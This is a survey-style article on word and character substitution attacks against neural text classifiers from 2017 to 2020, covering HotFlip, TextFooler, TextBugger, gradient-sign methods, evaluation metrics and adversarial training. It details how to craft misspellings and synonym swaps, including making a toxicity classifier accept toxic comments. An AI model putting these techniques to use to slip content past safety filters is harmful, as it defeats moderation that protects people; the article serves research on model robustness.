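# Word and character substitution attacks on neural text classifiers, 2017 to 2020

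## What a text classifier is and what it means to attack one

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. It might mark a film review as positive or negative, or file a news item under World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. A neural classifier learns to do this from thousands of labelled examples. For each new text it returns a score for every category, usually a probability, which researchers treat as the model's confidence. Between 2017 and 2020 several groups found that very small edits, such as changing one letter or swapping a few words for near-synonyms, could make these models misclassify texts that people still read correctly.

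*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example of an attack that changes a single letter. A neural classifier labeled a news item World with 57% confidence. The item said that Soweto, the South African township, "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism". When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier labeled the item Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" in a second item, about British party politics, moved it from World (75%) to Business (94%). In both cases the classifier was more confident in the wrong label than it had been in the right one. HotFlip chooses each letter change using the model's gradients, which are the derivatives of its error with respect to its input.

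The altered Soweto item is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model misclassifies it although a person would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

### How text becomes numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so text must first be converted to numbers. The conversion method determines how a typo or a synonym affects the model.

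The most literal way to turn text into numbers is to encode each character separately. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) uses an alphabet of 70 characters and represents each one as a one-hot vector of 70 entries, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. The word "mood" becomes four such vectors, and changing its last letter from "d" to "p" alters two entries in the last vector.

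Word-level models do the same with a list of known words, the vocabulary, but the one-hot vectors get very long. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) counted 18,765 distinct words in only 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. So the model uses a table with one row of numbers per word (300 numbers in Kim's case), and multiplying the one-hot vector by the table picks out that word's row, called its embedding. Kim took his embeddings from a model trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words with related meanings tend to be close together in these embeddings, but they aren't necessarily synonyms. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", which makes it harder to find synonyms by looking up neighbours.

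A word-level model commonly maps every word outside its vocabulary to a single entry, the unknown token. Vocabularies in neural translation, for comparison, typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words, according to *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015). If "terrible" is misspelled as "terrib1e", a person barely notices, but the model receives the same entry that it would receive for a rare surname. A word-level model also has no built-in way to represent that two spellings are related. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of "eventful" and "eventfull", which start out as two unconnected rows of the embedding table.

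Sub-word units are a compromise between whole words and single characters. Sennrich and colleagues produced them by adapting a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in the training words, merges the most common pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. This keeps frequent words whole and leaves rare ones in pieces. In their toy example, the algorithm learns from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". A misspelled word also breaks into smaller known pieces, so the model still receives units it knows, though not the same ones as for the correct spelling.

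Zhang and colleagues suggested that character-level models could learn misspellings naturally. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that typos can mislead these models because they produce an embedding for any string, so one wrong letter can move a word's embedding close to that of a different word. In their classifier, the embedding of "loral", an altered "local", was close to those of "moral" and "coral".

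### The victims

Four kinds of model recur in this literature.

The word-level convolutional network (CNN) slides small pattern detectors, or filters, along the text. A filter multiplies the embeddings in a window of a few words by learned weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a non-linear function to give one number per window. The network keeps only the largest number each filter produced anywhere in the text, so a filter's whole contribution can depend on one short phrase. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters each, so the network reduces a text of any length to 300 numbers, from which a final layer computes the probabilities.

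The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text one word at a time. At each step it computes new content g from the current word and its previous state, then updates its memory c, entry by entry, by the rule c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t). The "gates" f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to let in. A third gate controls what the network passes on. Because the network adds new content to its old memory, information from early words survives longer than in simpler recurrent networks.

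Character-level CNNs apply the same sliding filters to characters. Zhang and colleagues' version has nine layers and takes up to 1,014 characters, ignoring the rest. HotFlip mainly attacked a hybrid model that Kim and colleagues had designed to predict the next word. In this model, a CNN builds a vector for each word from its characters, and an LSTM then processes the word vectors in sequence.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT at Google. It is a Transformer, a network in which the representation of every token draws directly on every other token, and it splits text into sub-words from a list of 30,000. Pre-training uses 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens, masks most of them, and trains the model, among other things, to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then adds a single output layer on top of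 a special classification token at the front of the text and trains the whole model further on labelled examples. The base version has 110 million parameters, and a two-way sentiment task adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

These models differ little in accuracy on clean text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, reports test accuracies of 89.7% for a word-level CNN, 91.2% for a word-level LSTM and 92.2% for BERT, all trained on the same film reviews.

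### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack such as HotFlip, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and each exchange is called a query.

Black-box attacks differ in what the victim model returns. In a score-based attack, it returns confidence scores. If deleting one word from a review lowers the score for "positive" from 0.97 to 0.90, the attacker learns that the word matters, even though the label has not changed. In a decision-based or hard-label attack, the victim returns only the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the same deletion. TextFooler is a score-based attack. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has no knowledge of the victim's architecture, parameters or training data but can see its confidence scores.

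Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can see the classifier's scores, and built an attack that needs only the label. Small changes that leave the label the same give the attack no guidance, so it first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, accepted access to either scores or labels alone as realistic but objected to the number of queries, since one recent score-based attack had needed more than 2,000 per adversarial example on average. They also describe blind attacks, which see no output and mostly perform poorly.

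In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label is enough. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that this distinction disappears when there are only two classes.

### Tasks and datasets

The same handful of public datasets appears in paper after paper. The lengths below are the averages that Jin and colleagues report.

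| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| AG's News | Topic of news items (title and description) | 4 | 43 |
| MR | Sentiment of one-sentence film reviews | 2 | 20 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences, ten genres | 3 | 11 |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences, from image captions | 3 | 8 |

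Length in characters matters more for attacks on single letters. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) gives averages of 219 characters for AG's News and 710 for Yelp.

SNLI and MultiNLI test natural language inference, also called textual entailment. The model gets a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one SNLI pair labeled entailment, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". The length of 8 words counts only the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, who built SNLI, measured an average of 8.3 tokens per hypothesis and 14.1 per premise in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). In the altered SNLI pairs that Jin and colleagues print,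 only the hypothesis changes.

MultiNLI has longer premises, averaging 22.3 words, and draws on sources from telephone calls to travel guides. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, put only five of its ten genres in the training data. Papers therefore often report two results on MultiNLI, "matched" for the five genres in the training data and "mismatched" for the other five.

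### How to read the numbers

Papers report the damage in two ways. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful alteration has been applied. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the model gets wrong. Texts that the model already got wrong do not count, since there is nothing left to attack. This gives a simple conversion:

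success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

TextFooler cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%. Out of 1,000 reviews, the model classified 898 correctly before the attack and 3 after it, so the attack succeeded on 895 of 898, or 99.7%.

Jin and colleagues give the same figure, but this doesn't show which calculation they used, because counting all wrong answers (100 − 0.3) also gives 99.7%. Their SNLI result shows that they used the conversion. The accuracy of InferSent, a sentence-pair model, fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. The conversion gives 95.8%, which is the figure they report, while counting all wrong answers gives 96.5%.

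An attack's success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so the same drop gives different rates when the models start at different accuracies. TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1% on MR, and BERT's from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB. Both models lost about 77 points, but the success rates were 96% and 85%.

The other two figures are perturbation rate and query count. Perturbation rate is the percentage of words (or characters) that the attack changed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words to fool the LSTM, which is about eleven words in an average review. On SNLI it changed 18.5% to fool BERT, but that is only one or two words. Query count is the number of inputs that the attack sent to the victim per text. TextFooler needed 126 queries on average against the LSTM on MR and 666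 on the much longer IMDB reviews. Success rate and query count are still standard, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports both.

Comparing such figures across papers is risky. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) warned that researchers often tested their attacks on different samples and victim models.

### The two demands on every attack

An attack has to make the model misclassify a text without changing the label a human reader would give it. Without the second condition the problem is trivial, because an attacker could change "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", and the classifier would be correct to switch to "negative". Morris and colleagues used TextFooler to change "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", which is still clearly positive, but a BERT classifier went from 99% positive to 100% negative.

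A program can check the first demand with one query, but checking the second takes people, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label AG's News items, the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions. The drop is small, but even on the originals the median worker disagreed with the official label about one time in eight.

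Attacks use automatic tests, called constraints, in place of human judgement to decide whether an altered text counts. Jin and colleagues, for example, require that the model's answer changes and that a similarity score between the old and new text stays above a set threshold. From 2020 on, how well such scores match human judgement became a research question of its own. Jin and colleagues describe an error in their own method that illustrates the difficulty. The premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the hypothesis, "a kid is running", follows from it. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis hardly seems to change the sentence, but the hypothesis no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. A model that now answers "neutral" is right, but an automatic count would still record a successful attack.

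## Why image perturbation methods did not carry over to text, 2014 to 2017

Researchers studied adversarial examples in images before they looked for them in text. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the fast gradient sign method to change the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then labeled the panda a gibbon. Researchers tried to adapt this method in several early attacks on text classifiers.

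### The fast gradient sign method

To train a network, a program computes its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little probability, and adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. The fast gradient sign method leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. The entry is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss, and negative if darkening it would. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

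x' = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The attack needs one gradient computation. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why such small changes are enough. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift moves the total the same way. The total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of pixels. In an image with 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and an ε of 0.01, each pixel contributes about 0.0005, but the total moves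 by 5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this change, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single large step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may no longer hold by the end of the step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a refinement by Kurakin and co-workers. It takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value:

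x'(0) = x

x'(i) = clip(x'(i−1) + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x'(i−1)))

This iterated version worked better than the single step. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### Measuring a change to an image

Carlini and Wagner also set out the three measures of change in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the square root. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Here they are for two changes to a 10,000-pixel image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

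| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first change is nearly invisible and the second is a white speck, yet both have the same L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method limits L∞ to ε but does not limit L0, since it changes nearly every pixel.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. This is a limited problem for images, because people will see the same picture if the L∞ distance, the largest change to any pixel value, is small enough. In their most extreme example, they made the Inception v3 classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

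### Why a word cannot move slightly

*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) points out that any value from 0 to 255 is a valid pixel, but an arbitrary vector is hard to map to a valid word. Characters present a similar problem. If an attacker adds 0.01 to some entries of a character's one-hot vector, the result doesn't represent any character. The smallest possible substitution replaces one symbol with another. This changes two entries by 1 each, so the change has an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 1.41 for any two symbols.

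The fast gradient sign method also runs into problems with word embeddings, although it suits them better than raw text because their numbers can take any value. A white-box attacker can use the method to perturb each word's embedding, then substitute the real word whose embedding is nearest to the result. An invented vocabulary with two numbers per word illustrates the problem.

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" |
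|---|---|---|
| good | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 |
| great | (2.6, 1.8) | 1.0 |
| bad | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| parking | (0.8, 2.3) | 1.8 |

Suppose the review is "a good film", the vector for "good" is (2.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.8, 0.3). The signs of the gradient are (−1, +1), so the attack lowers the first number by ε and raises the second by ε. With ε = 0.2, the result is (1.8, 1.2). The classifier might well misclassify the review with this vector in place of "good", but no word has this vector. The nearest word is still "good", 0.28 away, so replacing the vector with the nearest word gives back the original review.

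With ε = 1, the attack moves "good" to (1.0, 2.0). The nearest word is "parking", 0.36 away, so the review becomes "a parking film". In this vocabulary, the nearest word changes from "good" to "parking" at an ε of about 0.63, and no step size produces "great" or "bad". The gradient is also only reliable close to "good", so switching to "parking" may not raise the loss.

It is also unclear which measure of change the attacker should keep small. The number of changed words is 1 whether "good" becomes "great" or "bad". Edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, is 4 for "great" and 3 for "bad", so the opposite is closer than the synonym by this measure. Embedding distance has the same weakness, as seen with "good" and "bad" in Kim's embeddings.

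Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) introduced the *TEXTBUGGER* attack in a paper of the same name and used four measures to compare each altered text with the original. Two compare the raw texts: edit distance, and the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in at least one. The other two compare vectors, one by straight-line distance and the other by a similarity score from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The encoder score is the only one of the four meant to capture meaning.

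Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that researchers must check whether a text attack leaves the text fluent and its correct label unchanged. Faint noise on a photograph is unlikely to change the correct label or make the image look unnatural.

### The first attempts

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, when they attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The set of valid embeddings is finite, so they could not set the coordinates freely and instead used the gradient to choose among real words. For a given word, they calculated whether each of its 128 coordinates should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. They then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose offset from the original best matched those directions,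 substituted it, and repeated this with other words until the label changed. In the invented vocabulary above, this rule also picks "parking", the only word with a lower first number and a higher second number than "good".

Papernot and colleagues' attack flipped the label of all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. However, the reviews came from the network's training set, on which it was 100% accurate, compared with 78.21% on unseen reviews. The altered texts were also easy to spot. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Papernot and colleagues left making the altered texts grammatical to future work.

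Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings instead of the text itself. During training they added noise of a fixed L2 length to the embeddings, in the direction that raised the loss most, and trained an LSTM to classify both the clean and noisy versions correctly. They first rescaled the embeddings, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that the noise no longer mattered. They said the method was not a defence, since the noisy embeddings match no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They used it to reduce overfitting. The error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reached 5.91%. The training also moved "bad" from third to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good".

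In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method directly to a character-level CNN. The attack changed the model's label for a description of a Suzuki motorcycle from Means of Transportation, which was correct, to Company. But it also filled the spaces with letters, so that "is a dual purpose motorcycle" became "isaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still produced misspellings, as in "purboce matorcycle".

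They then used the gradients only to identify important phrases. In each training text they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients. They called a word "hot" if it contained at least three of these, and joined neighbouring hot words into phrases. They chose what to insert from the most frequent hot phrases in a category, and where to make changes from the hot phrases in the text under attack. "Historic" was the most frequent hot phrase for the category Building. Inserting it before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed an article's classification from Company (99.7%) to Building (88.6%). Misspelling "film" as "flim" changed another's from Film (99.6%) to Company (99.0%).

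In a test, 23 students classified the original texts with 94.2% accuracy and the altered ones with 94.8%, and they located only 12 of 594 changes. But each adversarial example took about 15 minutes to make and required some manual work, and the main experiment covered just 26 cases. Some of the insertions were also invented facts, such as a sentence that put a light aircraft in a romantic film. These insertions change the meaning of a text, even though its topic label may stay the same.

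Samanta and Mehta automated the whole process. They used the gradient to approximate how much each word contributed to the current label, then went through the words in descending order of contribution. If a word was an adverb with a high score, the program deleted it. Otherwise, it drew a candidate from a pool. If the word was an adjective and the candidate an adverb, the program inserted the candidate before the word; if not, it replaced the word with the candidate. The pool held synonyms, typos that happen to be real words ("god" for "good") and genre keywords, which suggest one sentiment in general and the opposite in a particular genre. "Hilarious", for example, is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film.

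On IMDB, Samanta and Mehta's attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%, or to 57.31% without the genre keywords. These figures understate how often it worked, because the attack is designed to flip whatever label the classifier first gave, so it also corrects some wrong answers. It flipped the label on 90.64% of reviews with the keywords and 42.76% without them. Some edits damaged the text, changing "a real winner" to "a real whiner" and a "plotless comedy" to a "plotless funny". Samanta and Mehta also built an automatic version of Liang and colleagues' method, which succeeded on only 0.64% of reviews. They warned that it might not be an exact copy, but the result suggests that the original relied heavily on manual work.

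### Nearest-neighbour search put to the test

Li and colleagues later measured how well image methods work when nearest-neighbour search turns their output back into words. They tested the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which searches step by step for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. They attacked an LSTM with 90.7% accuracy on IMDB, and all the attacks except random edits had access to its gradients.

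| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.8% | 10% |
| Fast gradient sign + nearest neighbour | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| DeepFool + nearest neighbour | 26.3% | 3.6% |
| TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% |

The gradient carries useful information, since random edits to a similar share of words had almost no effect. But the gap between the image methods and TextBugger has more than one cause. TextBugger can misspell a word so that the model receives the unknown token, while nearest-neighbour search always returns a word from the vocabulary. Li and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, which may have contributed to the gap.

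Xu and colleagues tuned each attack until it brought an LSTM's accuracy on short Yelp reviews down from 96.8% to between 72% and 76%. They then compared the altered reviews with the originals using BLEU, a score for word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The fast gradient sign method with nearest-neighbour search scored 2.7 and DeepFool 3.1, so almost none of the original wording remained. A method that also took its replacements from nearest-neighbour search, but swapped them in one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words, scored 41.2. HotFlip, here restricted to swapping whole words, scored 80.0. Much of the damage to the text therefore seems to come from changing every word at once, although changing the whole input at once is what makes the method work on images.

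This is hard to reconcile with the 9.0% of words changed in Li and colleagues' test, which had a similar success rate. The datasets, review lengths and step sizes all differed, so neither figure shows how much the method generally alters a text.

### What did carry over

Gradients remained useful for deciding where to make a change. Liang and colleagues, Samanta and Mehta, and the white-box version of TextBugger use them to find the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, and HotFlip uses them to estimate the effect of each possible letter swap. Some later work returned to continuous perturbations. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024), for example, applies the fast gradient sign method to an encoded text and decodes the result into words.

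Adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples with their correct labels, also carried over to text. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new altered images throughout training, and their network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Samanta and Mehta retrained their CNN on altered reviews, its accuracy rose from 32.55% to 78.46% on the altered test set and from 74.53% to 78.00% on the original test set. This result covers only one attack. According to *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), adding adversarial texts to the training data sometimes helps against the method that produced them, but fails against methods left out of training.

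## HotFlip and gradient-guided character flips, 2017

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues considered only complete replacements of one character by another, which they called flips. They used the gradient to estimate how much each flip would raise the classifier's loss. This removed the nearest-neighbour step, in which a character's vector is moved slightly and then matched to a real character nearby.

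### Estimating the effect of a flip

The attack first runs a forward pass through the classifier to compute the loss on the text. A backward pass then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, each position has 70 derivatives, one for the current symbol and one for each of the 69 others.

As a vector, a flip from character a to character b has −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the gradient by this vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results leaves only two terms:

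estimated change in loss = (derivative at b) − (derivative at a)

One backward pass therefore scores every possible flip in the text, and the attacker only has to subtract and pick the largest result. Here are some invented numbers for the last letter of "mood", where the derivative at "d" is 0.3:

| New letter | Result | Derivative | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | mooP | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
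| p | moop | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| t | moot | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| n | moon | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The attack picks "mooP". Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out flips that produce a word in the vocabulary, because those flips are more likely to change the meaning, so the attack would have rejected "moot" and "moon" in any case. The last column shows the result of making each flip and running the classifier again, and by that measure "mooP" was the better choice.

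### Why the estimate can be wrong

A derivative measures how fast the loss changes at the current text. The fast gradient sign method moves the input only slightly from that point, but a character flip is a full step from 0 to 1, and the slope may be quite different by the end of that step.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the accuracy of gradient-based estimates on a system that translates German into English. In every word of a sentence, they made the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss, then compared the estimate with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the sentences perfectly and 0 that they didn't help to rank them. They considered this good enough for ranking changes.

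The estimate seems to be worse at picking the single best change from a large vocabulary. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) applied the same formula to whole tokens in a system that retrieves passages for search queries. The gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), the later token searches AutoPrompt and GCG evaluate large batches of candidates to offset this kind of error.

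### Beam search

HotFlip usually needs several flips, and it looks for a good combination with beam search. The attack scores all single changes to the original text and keeps the best b of them, where b is the beam width. It applies each of these, computes a new gradient for each altered text, scores all the possible second changes, and again keeps the best b sequences. The score of a sequence is the sum of its estimates, each taken at the text as it stood just before that change:

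score(c1, c2, c3) = estimate of c1 at x0 + estimate of c2 at x1 + estimate of c3 at x2

Here x0 is the original text, x1 is the text after change c1, and x2 is the text after c1 and c2.

The new gradients are computed on the altered texts, so the attack doesn't have to rely on gradients from the original. The search can also keep a flip with a slightly lower estimate. In the example above, a greedy search, which has a beam width of 1, would keep only "mooP", while a beam width of 2 would also keep "moop". But the summed score still includes 1.6 for "mooP" and 0.8 for "moop", even though the next forward pass shows that "moop" raised the loss more. In their work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the sum with the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next change, which worked better.

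In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) counted how many flips different searches needed to make a classifier accept a toxic (rude or disrespectful) comment. Greedy search needed 13.8 on average, while beam search needed 4.6 with a width of 5 and 4.5 with a width of 10. A slower variant, which used the gradient only to discard weak candidates and then ran the classifier on the rest, needed 3.2 flips, but each attack took nearly three times as long as with a beam width of 10. Most of the difference in flips came from comments full of repeated profanities, which need many flips. On the other 85% of comments, all four searches needed about two flips.

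The gradient's main advantage is that it reduces computation. With a beam width of 10, 4 flips, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, HotFlip processes up to 10 texts at each of 4 steps, for a total of about 40 forward passes and 40 backward passes. Running the classifier on every possible flip would take 200 × 70 = 14,000 queries for each of those texts, or about 560,000 in all.

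### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a sequence of flips. Each word has a fixed number of character slots, and a padding symbol fills the unused ones. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" changes the fourth slot from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t", so it takes two flips. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" moves six letters one slot to the left and puts padding in the seventh slot, so it takes seven flips. The attack adds up the estimates for all the flips.

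A long chain could get a high total just because it has many terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the total by the length of the chain's vector. Each flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so the vector for N flips has length √(2N). This is 1.41 for a single flip, 2 for "pas!t" and 3.74 for "owered". The correction may not matter much, since it made little difference in the later translation experiments.

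### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News against a classifier that combined a character-level CNN with an LSTM. They attacked 10% of the test set, using beam search with a width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached a set minimum. Even with the minimum at 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and so did random character changes made without access to the gradient.

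With the minimum at 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about nine in an item of average length. The single-letter changes to the Soweto and Labour Party items are therefore unusually small. About 80% of the changes were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Training the classifier on HotFlip's examples made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it.

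Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how the alterations affected human readers, using 600 items that the classifier had labeled correctly. They altered half of the items, causing the classifier to mislabel every one, and at least three crowd workers labeled each of the 600. The alterations lowered the workers' median accuracy by less than two points. The workers only had to name the topic, so the result is weak evidence about whether they noticed the typos.

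### Flipping whole words

The same formula works for whole words, with one derivative for each word in the vocabulary instead of one for each symbol. The difficulty is that the word that raises the loss most may well be an antonym. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's word-level CNN on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, they added several constraints:

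- The two words' embeddings must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. This measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The attack may not replace stop words, such as "the" and "of", or swap a word for another form of itself.

Only 41 sentences, 2% of those that the classifier had labeled correctly, yielded an adversarial example with one or two flips. Several of these replaced a positive word in a negative review with a stronger positive word. For example, one critic wrote that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the classifier's prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models. But the result depends heavily on the constraints, and the researchers did not report how many examples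 a looser threshold would have allowed.

### Why character models are brittle

Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the vulnerability of character-level models to their embeddings. These models compute an embedding for any string, including typos, and the researchers argued that these embeddings are packed more densely than a word-level model's fixed set. When one deletion changed "lowered" to "owered", the nearest neighbours were "powered" and "empowered", and "lowered" was not among the top five. The researchers chose their examples to show this effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

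Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared different kinds of models on SST. Their attack tried every way of swapping, dropping, adding or mistyping one letter in a word, leaving the first and last letters unchanged. For a second edit, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched again.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean text | After one edit | After two edits |
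|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Character-level LSTM | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT (sub-words) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

One edit fooled the word-level model on about 26% of the sentences it had classified correctly, the character-level model on 54%, and BERT on 49%. Pruthi and colleagues attributed this to the number of options the attacker has. Almost any misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word-level model the same unknown token, so if that token doesn't change the label, trying other misspellings of the word rarely helps. A character-level or sub-word model receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can search for the most damaging one. This fits well with the explanation based on dense embeddings and also accounts for the BERT result.

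### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip runs a new search for each text and needs the victim model's gradients to do so. Gil and colleagues trained a second network to imitate it. They first trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and ran HotFlip on the toxic ones until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the position and new character as the target. The second network encodes the characters with a bidirectional LSTM, then predicts which position to change and which of 96 characters to put there.

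The best version of the network needed 5.05 flips per comment, compared with 56 for random flips. HotFlip needed slightly fewer with a beam width of 5 or 10, but the network was 19 times faster than the width-5 search and 39 times faster than the width-10 search. Once trained, the network needs no gradients, so it can also attack a classifier whose parameters are secret.

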